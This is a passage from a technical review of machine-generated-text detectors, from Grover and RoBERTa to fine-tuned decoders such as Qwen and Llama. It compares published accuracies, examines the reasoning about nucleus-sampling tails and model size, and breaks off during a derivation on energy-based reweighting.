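Grover has the architecture of GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base (12 layers, 124 million parameters), Large (24 layers, 355 million) and Mega (48 layers, 1.5 billion). It differs from GPT-2 in its training text, RealNews, which is 120 gigabytes of articles that the researchers collected from 5,000 news sites. Each article comes with its site, date, authors and headline, and Grover learned to write any of these, or the article itself, from the others. Someone can therefore give it a headline and the name of a newspaper and get an article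 in that newspaper's style.

Specialising in news improved Grover's performance. On articles from April 2019, Grover's perplexity was more than 5 points lower than that of GPT-2 models with the same architecture. Human raters also found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it (2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 2.19 for the originals).

For the detection tests, Zellers and colleagues imagined a platform that has plenty of genuine news but few known fakes from any one source. They took 10,000 human articles from April 2019 and had Grover write new text for another 10,000, using each article's headline and other details. They used 10,000 of these articles for training, 5,000 of each kind, along with 2,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. Grover's pretraining text ended in March 2019, so a Grover detector couldn't recognise a human article from pretraining.

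In the unpaired test, the detector labels one article at a time. In the paired test, it is given a human article and a machine article with the same headline and details, and must score the machine article as more likely to be machine-written. The paired test is easier because the detector doesn't need a single threshold that works for every article.

The researchers generated all the machine articles with nucleus sampling. For each combination of generator and detector, they tried several values of p between 0.9 and 1 and reported the result for the value at which the detector performed worst on the validation articles. Two detectors tested against the same generator may therefore have seen text sampled with different values of p.

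### The detectors and their scores

The researchers turned Grover and GPT-2 into detectors by putting a classification symbol at the end of each article and adding a linear layer that reads the symbol's vector. They put the symbol at the end because a left-to-right model has access to the whole article at that point.

BERT needed more preparation, which the paper describes in an appendix. The researchers continued its pretraining on RealNews for 50,000 steps of 256 sequences each. Grover's articles can run to 1,024 tokens, twice BERT's limit, so the researchers also gave BERT new position vectors for the second half and trained it at the full length. They kept the paired text spans from BERT's original pretraining, putting the headline and other details in the first span and the article in the second.

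The fine-tuning also differed. The Grover and GPT-2 detectors were trained on the labelled articles for ten passes, with next-word prediction as a secondary task. BERT was trained for five passes without the secondary task. The researchers chose these settings after a search for each kind of model, so they may suit BERT well enough, but the comparison isn't strictly like for like.

The unpaired accuracies are below. FastText, the simplest detector, relies on words and short word sequences and had no pretraining.

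| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Against Grover-Mega (%) | Against Grover-Large (%) | Against Grover-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1,500 | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover-Large | 355 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| BERT-Large | 340 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| Grover-Base | 124 | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| BERT-Base | 110 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
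| FastText | 11 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 69.7 |

At any given size, Grover is the best detector of Grover's articles, but the margin is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares 92% for Grover with 73% for the best alternatives, but the 92% comes from a detector with more than four times as many parameters as any rival. Among detectors of about 350 million parameters, Grover scores 79.5% against the largest generator, GPT-2 scores 70.1% and BERT scores 68.0%.

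### The effect of size

A Grover detector is about 90% accurate when it is the same size as the generator, above 98% when it is larger, and below 81% when it is smaller. A larger generator writes text that is closer to human writing, and a larger detector finds more of the remaining differences.

This pattern counts against the idea that a generator is the best detector of its own text. Grover-Base gets 90.0% of its own articles right, while Grover-Large gets 98.7% of them and Grover-Mega 99.8%. Even BERT-Large, which has a different architecture and reads in both directions, scores 93.7%, so extra size can evidently make up for being less similar to the generator.

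Articles from a related generator are also useful for training. When Zellers and colleagues had only 16 to 256 Grover-Mega articles in the training set, accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they filled the rest of the set with articles by Grover-Large, accuracy rose to about 78%.

### The missing tail

Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's success as a detector to the way it generates text. During training, Grover always predicts the next word of a human text, but when it writes, it continues its own text, a mismatch known as exposure bias. One odd word then makes further odd words more likely. Under plain sampling, Grover-Mega's articles had a higher perplexity than human ones, as measured by Grover-Mega itself, and the gap widened as the articles went on.

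Nucleus sampling keeps most of the odd words out, but it leaves a trace of its own. With p = 0.96, Grover never draws from the least likely 4% of its probability distribution, known as the tail, whereas human writers sometimes do. If each human word has a 96% chance of falling inside the nucleus, then the chance that a human text of n tokens stays inside it throughout is

0.96ⁿ

This is 1.7% for 100 tokens and about one in 200,000 for 300 tokens. Grover's articles always stay inside the nucleus, so a single word outside it proves that Grover did not write the text with that setting.

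The formula assumes that human words fall in Grover's tail as often as Grover's own probabilities imply. Human writers may use tail words more or less often, and these words probably come in clusters, for example around unusual names. The nucleus also tends to hold slightly more than 96% of the probability, because it includes the full probability of the last word admitted. If only 2% of human words fell in the tail, about 13% of 100-token human texts would contain no tail words. At 300 tokens, only 0.2% would, so the argument still works well for full articles even if the assumption is somewhat wrong.

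To use this evidence, a detector has to identify the words in the tail, which depend on the generator's ranking. In the earlier example, the generator's nucleus after "my dog is" contains "barking", "asleep" and "old", but not "hairy". A detector that assigns "hairy" a higher probability than "old" would not treat "hairy" as a tail word in the human sentence "my dog is hairy", and might mistake "old" for one in the machine's "my dog is old".

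Suppose a detector with the generator's exact ranking finds four tail words in a typical human text of 100 tokens and none in a machine text. A detector with a different ranking might find four in the human text and three in the machine text. Since these counts vary by about two from one text to the next, a difference of one would be almost useless for telling the texts apart. Zellers and colleagues suggest that BERT has this problem.

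They support the explanation with the sampling thresholds at which each detector had the most difficulty. Detection was generally hardest for p between 0.92 and 0.98, because higher values let in odd words and lower values cut off a noticeable amount of the tail. For BERT-Large, however, the hardest value was considerably lower than for Grover-Large. Removing more of the tail did not seem to help BERT much.

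This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that BERT may rely mainly on words that don't suit their context, since a lower p removes more of those. In that case, BERT would struggle because the generated text is good, and its difficulty would be little evidence of whether it can find the tail.

Judging by its scores, Grover doesn't seem to locate the tail very precisely either. A detector that did could label every article with a tail word as human and every other article as machine-written. By the formula above, it would be more than 99% accurate on texts of 100 tokens. Grover-Mega reached 91.6% on much longer articles, with machine-written ones it had generated itself. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples must have taught the detector to use only part of the evidence from tail words, or to use something else. Someone who has the generator, its prompt and its sampling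 setting would do better to check whether each word lies in the nucleus than to train a detector.

### Reading direction, news text and shared weights

Zellers and colleagues also suggest that a detector that reads from left to right may be best at spotting the traces of generation. If so, they note, generators that write words in another order might escape a Grover detector. They mention a similar result from their earlier work on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, where a detector built from GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, beat BERT-Base at telling human sentence endings from those written by GPT.

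We can check this against the GPT-2 rows in the table. GPT-2 has the same architecture as Grover, reads in the same direction and had the same fine-tuning settings, but it lacks Grover's training on news. The 355-million-parameter GPT-2 trails Grover-Large by 9.4 points on text from Grover-Mega, 13.8 on text from Grover-Large and 10.7 on text from Grover-Base. Reading direction therefore can't explain any of this gap.

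Shared weights can explain some of Grover's advantage in detecting its own text. To limit the overlap, the researchers started each Grover detector from a copy saved after 700,000 training steps and used the copy saved after 800,000 steps as the generator. But a network seven eighths of the way through its training is still similar to the finished one, so when Grover-Large classifies articles by Grover-Large, it starts with a ranking of words close to the generator's.

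But Grover-Large still leads GPT-2 by about 10 points on articles from Grover-Mega and Grover-Base, which differ from it in size and share none of its weights. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the news data and format that all the Grover models were trained on and GPT-2 was not.

If news training accounts for so much, the amount BERT had matters. Its 50,000 steps of adaptation covered 12.8 million sequences. On the paper's schedule for Grover-Mega, a Grover detector had processed 358 million sequences of the same length, about 28 times as many. BERT also had to learn to use its new position vectors in that time, and cloze training makes it predict only a fraction of the tokens. Zellers and colleagues say that Grover still leads BERT after controlling for the subject of the text, but this control is weak.

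BERT and GPT-2 are the only two detectors in the table that differ in reading direction and are both not Grover models. GPT-2 beats BERT-Large by 2.1 points on text from Grover-Mega, but BERT-Large wins on text from the smaller generators, by 78.9% to 77.2% and by 93.7% to 88.0%. These results seem to favour two-sided reading slightly, but BERT had 50,000 steps of training on RealNews, while GPT-2 saw only the news in its general web text. With the same training on RealNews, GPT-2 might have closed the gap or overtaken BERT. An encoder pretrained on RealNews for as long as Grover would have been even more informative, but the study didn't include one.

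Even the order of BERT and GPT-2 against Grover-Mega changed between versions of the Grover paper. *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces scores from the first version, in which BERT-Large has 73.1% and GPT-2 of similar size 70.1%. The final version reverses that order, and the 73% in its summary appears to be left over from the first. In the early paired results, BERT-Base also beats Grover-Base, by 80.0% to 77.5%. Revisions to the experiment can move these differences by five points, so a gap of two or three points is too small to support a claim about which architecture suits detection.

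### RoBERTa on Grover's articles

Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI found that RoBERTa detects GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 of equal size does, though they gave no figures. This is a more serious challenge to the hypothesis than BERT's results are. The GPT-2 detector had every advantage that Grover had in the other test, including the generator's vocabulary and training text. If likeness to the generator were decisive, the GPT-2 detector should have done better than RoBERTa.

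Zhong and colleagues provide figures for a similar comparison on Grover's own ground. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on 10,000 labelled articles from the Grover team's data, with Grover-Mega as the generator and p = 0.96, and set their results beside the early published scores:

| Detector | Unpaired (%) | Paired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Large | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Grover-Base | 70.1 | 77.5 |
| BERT-Base | 67.2 | 80.0 |
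| XLNet | 77.1 | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 80.7 | 89.2 |

RoBERTa-Base is about the size of Grover-Base but scores more than 10 points higher in both tests. It matches Grover-Large, which is nearly three times its size. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders and so uses context from both sides, scores slightly lower than RoBERTa-Base.

The comparison is imperfect because Zhong and colleagues copied the Grover scores from the earlier paper, which tested each detector at the sampling threshold that was hardest for it, while RoBERTa was tested at p = 0.96 throughout. That value is within the hardest range, so it probably didn't make RoBERTa's task much easier, and the difference in thresholds would have to account for 10 points for Grover-Base to score higher.

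RoBERTa's success suggests that BERT is a poor representative of encoders. Both are bidirectional and have nearly the same architecture, yet RoBERTa-Base scores 13.5 points higher in the unpaired test. RoBERTa had much more pretraining, on text that included a large collection of news. Its lead over BERT, like Grover's lead over GPT-2, therefore supports the view that exposure to the right kind of text matters a great deal. Explaining these leads doesn't require the detector to read in the same direction as the generator.

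A shortage of labelled examples can't be the main reason for BERT's poor showing, because Zhong and colleagues' RoBERTa detector matched Grover-Large with only 10,000. The amount of data might otherwise have reconciled the Grover and OpenAI findings, since a detector with few examples could depend heavily on prior knowledge of the generator, while one with many could learn the differences for itself. OpenAI's public data does offer far more examples than the Grover team used, and Zhong and colleagues trained on 500,000 texts from it.

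Zhong and colleagues then added information about the people, places and organisations that an article names. They found that human writers are more likely to mention the same ones again in the next sentence or two. With this addition, their detector reached 84.9% in the unpaired test. Repeated names have no obvious connection with the tail of Grover's distribution, so a detector can evidently improve without locating that tail more accurately.

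In these results, the largest Grover is still the best detector of its own articles. Zhong and colleagues left it out of their comparison because of its size and because it was the generator. They left GPT-2 out of a second experiment, on GPT-2's text, for the same reason. Directly comparing a generator with an equally large, well-trained encoder would have tested the hypothesis much better.

### Grover detectors on other generators' text

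The hypothesis also implies that a Grover detector should do worse on text from generators less like Grover. Several groups have applied the published detector to such text, usually without retraining it.

Early results on GPT-2 were mixed. Solaiman and colleagues describe a study by Adelani and colleagues in which Grover reached 97% accuracy on Amazon reviews written by a fine-tuned GPT-2. They also include a report by the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing. In a small sample, the Grover-Mega detector caught far fewer of the extremist texts this produced than of ordinary GPT-2 texts, although it labelled nearly all the human texts correctly. The Middlebury researchers point out that if a detector almost never flags human texts, it can still be useful for judging a whole network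 of accounts, because even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would be suspicious.

That last condition did not hold in a larger test. *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, by Uchendu, Le and colleagues, used 1,066 human news articles, mostly about politics, and articles that eight generators wrote from the same headlines. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of articles assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class that the detector finds). With equal numbers of human and machine articles, a detector that puts everything in the target class gets an F1 score of 0.67.

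The published Grover detector scored 0.81 on Grover's articles and between 0.69 and 0.78 on those of the other seven generators. Its lowest scores were on XLM (0.69) and GPT-2 (0.70). XLM's architecture is less closely related to Grover's, but GPT-2's is the same. A shared architecture was therefore not enough for the detector to do as well on GPT-2's articles as on Grover's.

When Uchendu and colleagues pooled the generators, the detector's recall was 56%. Its precision fell from 81% to 33% when they reduced the share of human articles from half to one ninth. Precision falls this way only if human articles are the target class, so the detector must have labelled about 44% of them as machine text.

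A RoBERTa detector of the kind OpenAI released did even worse without retraining, with an average F1 of 0.65 against Grover's 0.75. After further training on a fifth of the new data, the RoBERTa detector averaged 0.97. Nobody retrained Grover, so this doesn't show that RoBERTa is better suited to the task. The new data may also have been easy to learn. A small recurrent network scored 0.998 on Grover's articles after training on them, which suggests that some superficial feature, perhaps formatting, made them easy to detect.

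Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *TURINGBENCH*, repeated the exercise with 19 generators, including GPT-3, and halved the length of the test articles. The published Grover-Large detector averaged an F1 of 0.56, and OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector averaged 0.60. BERT and RoBERTa, which the researchers fine-tuned separately for each generator, both averaged 0.85.

The Grover team argued that developers should release their generators so that others could build detectors from them. The TuringBench results suggest that a sample of a generator's text can largely substitute for the generator itself. BERT and RoBERTa did not use the weights of the 19 generators, but they still did far better than a detector built from the wrong kind of generator.

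## The case for large left-to-right models as detectors

The largest detector in the Grover study had 1.5 billion parameters, while competing detectors had at most 355 million. Some publicly available decoders are now several times larger than Grover and were trained on trillions of tokens. Researchers who fine-tune these models argue that model size and breadth of pretraining matter more than reading direction or similarity to the generator. On this view, a large decoder outperforms a BERT-style encoder despite reading only from left to right, even on text from unrelated generators.

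The formula for the ideal score, log P_H(x) − log P_M(x), gives some reason to expect large left-to-right models to be good detectors. Left-to-right pretraining on human text trains a network to estimate the first term, and a larger network trained on more text estimates it better. A larger encoder would presumably also model human writing better, but developers have devoted most of their compute to decoders.

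### Adapting a decoder

As in the Grover detectors, the natural choice is to compute the label from the last token's vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder from Alibaba with 7.6 billion parameters, each vector has 3,584 numbers, so a linear layer that turns one into a score has 3,585 parameters.

Researchers can train this layer alone or adjust the network beneath it as well. Adjusting all 7.6 billion weights takes a great deal of memory, so most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For an input vector x, the layer then computes

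Wx + B(Ax)

instead of Wx. If the rank is 16, A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 numbers into a correction to the output. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network.

The query matrix in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 × 3,584 weights, or about 12.8 million. At rank 16, the adapter matrices A and B together have 2 × 16 × 3,584 = 114,688 weights, or 0.9% as many. The attention output matrix has the same shape, so its adapter is the same size. The key and value matrices have only 512 outputs each, so their adapters have 65,536 weights each. Adapters for all four matrices total 360,448 weights, compared with 29.4 million frozen ones. Across the model's 28 layers, that makes about 10 million adapter weights, not counting any adapters on the other parts of each layer.

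A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at low precision, typically 4 bits each. A model with 24 billion parameters then needs about 12 gigabytes for its weights instead of 48.

### The Chinese comparison

The most striking result for decoders comes from Jin and colleagues' study of Chinese text. They used data from a 2025 public competition held by NLPCC, a conference on Chinese language processing. The data consist of short passages on several subjects, split into training, development and test sets. They fine-tuned Chinese versions of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in full, using the fill-in template. They also used LoRA to adapt two decoders, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has the same architecture but had further training to imitate a larger reasoning model. FastText was again the simplest detector.

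| Detector | Training accuracy (%) | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Human test texts wrongly flagged (%) | Machine test texts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.7 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 6.6 | 59.3 |
| BERT-large | 98.7 | 90.4 | 79.3 | 14.7 | 73.3 |
| FastText | 99.9 | 92.4 | 83.5 | 16.5 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, rank 16 | – | – | 92.9 | 14.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 16 | – | – | 95.9 | 7.9 | 99.8 |

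The encoders fitted the training data almost perfectly and did well on the development set, but lost 11 to 18 points on the test set. The test passages evidently differ from the others, though the paper does not say how. A plain word-and-phrase classifier was less affected by the change than either encoder.

A badly placed threshold can't explain the encoders' poor results, because they caught less machine text than the left-to-right models even when both wrongly flagged similar shares of human text. At similar rates of false flags, RoBERTa caught 59% of the machine text and Qwen caught nearly all of it. The same pattern holds for BERT and the DeepSeek model, which each wrongly flagged around 14% of human text.

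Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Jin and colleagues ran Qwen at ranks 4, 8 and 16 and got test accuracies of 94.3%, 93.8% and 95.9%. Their text describes rank 8 as a modest gain over rank 4 for both decoders, but their figures show a drop for both. Picking the best of three ranks by test accuracy slightly overstates Qwen's performance, but even its worst run is 10 points above FastText.

So the decoders really did win here. The reason is much harder to establish, because the two kinds of detector differ in almost everything:

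- **Size.** Qwen has about 23 times as many parameters as either encoder.
- **Pretraining text.** Jin and colleagues give 2.4 trillion tokens for Qwen and fewer than 6 billion words for the Chinese RoBERTa, a difference of several hundred times.
- **Fine-tuning.** The encoders could adjust all of their roughly 330 million weights to fit the training set. LoRA gave the decoders far fewer to adjust, which may have protected them from learning its quirks.
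- **Readout.** The encoders filled in masked characters, while the decoders used a new linear layer. The paper's conclusion concedes that the researchers never compared the template systematically with a standard layer.

Jin and colleagues attribute the result mainly to Qwen's large-scale generative pretraining. That is plausible, but their results would look much the same if the main cause were LoRA, which limits how much fine-tuning changes the model. They did not train an encoder with LoRA adapters, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

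The DeepSeek model adds a little evidence that what a decoder learned before fine-tuning affects detection. It matches Qwen in size, architecture and fine-tuning, yet trails it by 3 to 5 points at every rank. Both decoders share the same original pretraining, though, so their wins over the encoders are not independent.

#### The first-token problem

Jin and colleagues say that the decoders' linear layer read the first token's vector, which can't be used to tell passages apart under a causal mask. A detector built that way would score about 50%.

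The rest of the paper doesn't clear this up. The description of the experimental set-up repeats the claim about the first token, and the architecture diagram shows masked attention. One sentence mentions a classification token, but another says decoders have none.

Most likely, the code used the last token, as is usual for decoders, and the paper misreports this. In that case, the result is still evidence for left-to-right models. If the code instead let attention run both ways, Qwen was acting as a large encoder, and the result would not be evidence against reading in both directions.

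### EditLens and its backbones

English-language evidence comes from *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a detector designed to measure how much a language model has changed a human text, as well as to recognise text that a model wrote outright. Its training set has 60,000 reviews, stories, news items and educational articles, divided among human originals, machine-written counterparts and human texts that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash had edited.

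Machine-edited text is harder to detect, partly because the changes may be small and partly because editing affects text differently from generation. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that generated text had more varied vocabulary and higher word entropy (a more even spread of word frequencies) than human text, while editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy. A detector built only to recognize generated text may therefore be of little use on edited text.

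To label the edited texts, Thai and colleagues measured how much each differed from its original. One measure was the distance between vector representations of the two texts, and the other was the share of phrases with no close match in the original. They then used QLoRA to adapt four decoders, called backbones, to predict this difference from the edited text alone. The table gives the macro F1 (the average of the three classes' F1 scores) for sorting texts into human, edited and machine-written.

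| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Trained on vector distance | Trained on phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 0.896 | 0.899 |
| Mistral Small | 24 | 0.904 | 0.899 |

Larger backbones do slightly better, though with phrase matching the gain stops at 8 billion parameters. Other design choices matter about as much as size. The scores above come from models that assign a probability to each of four levels of editing and then take the weighted average. When Thai and colleagues had the 24-billion-parameter model predict a single number instead, its score on vector distance fell from 0.904 to 0.861, roughly the level of the small Llama models.

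EditLens beat all the commercial detectors and untrained methods it was compared with at three-way classification. The EditLens paper doesn't test an encoder backbone, so its results can't show whether a decoder was necessary.

### An encoder and a decoder on the same data

Pangram, where three of the paper's four authors work, later filled this gap. It trained two detectors for one pass over the EditLens data and released them for free. One uses RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) and the other uses Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Pangram tested both on familiar kinds of text, on emails, and on text from Llama 3.3 70B, a generator absent from the training data. The two-way test excludes edited text.

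| Test (macro F1) | RoBERTa, two-way | Llama, two-way | RoBERTa, three-way | Llama, three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.895 |
| Emails | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.673 | 0.868 |
| New generator | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.920 |

On text like its training data, the encoder is nearly as good as a decoder eight times its size, but it falls further behind when the text changes, as in the Chinese study. On emails, both detectors wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human messages, but RoBERTa missed 6.8% of machine-written ones and Llama missed 0.4%. On another set of 10,000 texts, mostly machine-written, RoBERTa missed 28.8% and Llama 6.2%.

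The new-generator test may favour the decoder for a reason unrelated to size. Llama 3.3 wrote the text and the winning detector is a smaller Llama, so if resembling the generator helps at all, it would help here. The emails are a cleaner test because models from the same three companies wrote the machine text in both training and testing. Even there, the decoder could read 1,024 tokens of each text and RoBERTa only 512, which may have reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on longer messages.

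Pangram ran these tests on its own products, but it gives both detectors away for non-commercial use and sells a stronger one, so it has no obvious reason to favour one free model over the other. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) independently tested the released RoBERTa encoder in *MIXDETECT* and got three-way scores of 0.881, 0.674 and 0.860, almost exactly Pangram's figures.

Bao and colleagues also trained a detector on the EditLens data, with a label for every word instead of one for the whole text. It scored 0.916 on familiar text, 0.865 on emails and 0.893 on the new generator, beating RoBERTa on all three and roughly matching Llama on emails. The training data therefore allows a better result on emails than RoBERTa's, and using a 3-billion-parameter Llama isn't the only way to get one.

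### Detection without changing the decoder

Large decoders may need very little fine-tuning. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, froze 16 decoders of 3 to 14 billion parameters and trained only a linear layer on top of each. The training set held 100 million tokens of human text and text from 21 generators.

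Their detectors label every token separately, in the hope of handling documents that mix human and machine writing. Since a token's own vector contains no information about later words, the researchers join it to the vector of the last token before applying the linear layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, that layer has 2 × 3,584 + 1 = 7,169 parameters.

All 16 detectors labelled between 99.3% and 99.6% of test tokens correctly. Model size made almost no difference. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all scored 99.3%. Pretraining and instruction tuning had apparently already arranged the models' vectors so that a flat boundary separates human from machine text.

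However, the task may have been easy. Every generator in the test set also appears in the training set. Counting by token gives more weight to long texts, which are usually easier to classify. Gromadzki and colleagues warn that the controlled way they produced the data may also have helped.

They also report 88.0% for a published detector based on DeBERTa, a more recent encoder, but this result is weak evidence about encoders in general. The detector was trained on other data, it read at most 768 tokens of texts that could run to 8,192, and its score was computed over whole texts instead of tokens. Its AUROC of 0.974 suggests that a better threshold would have recovered much of the lost score.

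The same study indirectly tests the Grover team's hypothesis. Gromadzki and colleagues expected each model to be the best detector of its own text, and trained 20 decoders to pick out their own output from a mixture of human writing and other models' text. They also trained 16 of these to pick out text from GPT-4.1 nano, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. All 16 detected GPT-4.1 nano's text more accurately (91% to 95%) than their own (78% to 92%).

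GPT-4.1 nano may just have a more distinctive style. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to use the decoders to detect one another's text. Still, the models evidently had no great advantage in detecting their own text. The 20 self-detectors and one for GPT-4.1 nano, combined into a system with 416 billion parameters, classified only 71% of texts correctly, because a false alarm from any one of the 21 was enough to label a human text as machine-written.

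### Asking a chat model for a verdict

All the decoders discussed so far learned the task from labelled examples, even if only in a final layer. Many people instead paste a passage into a chatbot and ask whether a machine wrote it, which is a much weaker method.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, tested left-to-right models as detectors on answers to questions, with ChatGPT as the generator in one dataset (HC3) and Mistral-7B in the other (ELI5). For models they could run themselves, they compared the probabilities of the two possible labels as the next word. If a model gives "llm" a probability of 0.3 and "human" 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. They could reach GPT-4o-mini only through OpenAI's service, so they had it rate seven features of the text and then give a total score out of 100. In a second version of the test, the models reasoned in writing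 before deciding. The figures are AUROCs.

| Model | Direct, HC3 | Direct, ELI5 | With reasoning, HC3 | With reasoning, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.565 | 0.507 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.522 | 0.521 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.639 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.751 | 0.677 | 0.599 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.669 | 0.729 | 0.662 | 0.800 |
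| GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 0.909 | 0.806 | 0.774 |

The best open model reached 0.898, but on only 30 texts. If half of them were human-written, the standard error is about 0.06, so the true value could easily be 0.8. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.909 on 200 texts, a figure accurate to within about 0.04. For comparison, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with 125 million parameters scored at least 0.966 even when its training data came from the other dataset. Baidya and colleagues got about 0.91 on both datasets from the smallest GPT-2, with no training for detection, using only the perplexity it gave each text.

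Prompted verdicts also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Llama 2's AUROC ranged from 0.363 to 0.705 until the researchers reversed the question, asking whether a human had written the text, and corrected for the model's tendency to answer "no". The correction subtracts the same amount from every text's score, which can't change the AUROC, so the new wording must account for most of the improvement. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually lowered the AUROC. For Qwen2.5 14B on HC3, it fell from 0.669 to 0.315, well below guessing.

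Baidya and colleagues' conclusion that a model can't reliably detect its own output is too strong. Mistral-7B scored between 0.363 and 0.540 as a detector, but at 0.363 its answers would have been informative if reversed, as was also true of Llama 2's answers to the badly worded prompt. The Grover detectors also recognised their own generator's text well after fine-tuning.

The models that Gromadzki and colleagues froze included two of the prompted ones, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a trained linear layer, each classified more than 99% of tokens correctly. The datasets differ, but the gap between these results and the prompted scores is so wide that the models' vectors probably contain much more information about authorship than their answers to prompts show. The benchmark's chat models are also well behind the best now available, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a current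 model would do.

### What the extra size costs

Defenders of encoders can reply that none of these comparisons is between evenly matched models. Even in the closest one, Pangram's, the decoder is more than eight times the size of the encoder, so its advantage may have nothing to do with its architecture. They can also point out that the decoder takes more compute to run.

Processing a passage takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For 300 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B needs about 4.6 trillion operations and BERT-large about 0.2 trillion. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen also needs about 15 gigabytes of memory and BERT-large about 0.7. LoRA doesn't reduce either requirement, because the detector still runs the whole network. Speed also depends on the hardware and on how many texts it processes at once, so these figures are only a rough guide to relative speed.

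The difference in cost hardly matters to someone checking a few documents, since both of Pangram's free detectors run on a MacBook. Training is also practical, as Thai and colleagues needed about eight hours on eight data-centre GPUs to train their 24-billion-parameter model. Decoders also accept much longer inputs than BERT or RoBERTa, so long documents don't have to be split. The cost becomes serious for a platform that screens millions of posts a day, where using a decoder 23 times the size could make the bill about 20 times as large.

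Jin and colleagues suggest first filtering texts with a detector that needs little compute, such as FastText, so that the decoder has fewer to check. The filter would need a very cautious threshold for passing texts as human, because FastText passed 16.5% of the machine texts in their test set as human, and in such a system the decoder would never have checked them.

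## Whether the gain comes from reading direction, model size or pretraining data

In most comparisons of encoders and decoders as detectors, the better detector is also larger or was pretrained on more text. Some experiments from 2020 and 2025 keep model size and pretraining text the same, but only the earliest trains detectors.

### What differed between Facebook's two Transformers

The gain of four to six points that Bakhtin and colleagues report for their bidirectional detector is the best-known figure in favour of cloze pretraining. Their two Transformers had vectors of the same length, 1,024 numbers, and the same number of attention heads. They differed in most other respects:

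| | Left-to-right detector | Bidirectional detector |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 203 | 355 |
| Parameters outside the vocabulary table (millions) | 151 | 304 |
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Attention | Causal | Bidirectional |
| Pretraining task | Next word | Cloze |
| Pretraining text | The study's own collections | RoBERTa's broader mixture |
| Vector used for the score | Average over all positions | First position |

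Several of these differences could have raised accuracy. The bidirectional detector had twice as many parameters outside the vocabulary table, and nearly all the computation uses those parameters. Depth can matter even when the number of parameters stays the same. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper from the same group, reports two generators with 203 million parameters each. The 12-layer generator had a perplexity of 17.6 on CCNews test text, and the 24-layer one had 14.9.

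RoBERTa's pretraining text may have helped because it was more varied and because it included a large news crawl and the same corpus of books that the Facebook group used. Some of the human test passages in Books and CCNews may therefore have been in RoBERTa's pretraining data.

Model size alone could explain how all the Transformers in the study ranked, since BERT-base, the smallest, did worst and the RoBERTa-based detector, the largest, did best. The accuracy gain comes from all the factors in the table combined, so it can't be credited to cloze pretraining alone.

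### Measuring a detector by how well it corrects the generator

Deng and colleagues wanted to improve a generator, but their method also measures how much a detector has learned. They multiply the generator's probability for each passage, P_M(x), by exp(s(x)), where s is the detector's score. Passages with high scores become more likely and passages with low scores less likely. Dividing by a constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 again:

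Q(x) = P_M(x) exp(s(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ P_M(x) exp(s(x))

The ideal score is log P_H(x) − log P_M(x). With that score, the numerator becomes P_M(x) × P_H(x)/P_M(x) = P_H(x), and Z is 1. An ideal detector would therefore turn the generator into a perfect model of human text.

A real detector corrects the generator only partly. Write E_H for an average over human passages. Reweighting raises the average log-probability of human text by

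G = E_H[log Q(x) − log P_M(x)] = E_H[s(x)] − log Z

For the ideal detector, G equals D, the average of the ideal score over human passages. For any other detector, the shortfall is

D − G = E_H[log P_H(x) − log Q(x)]

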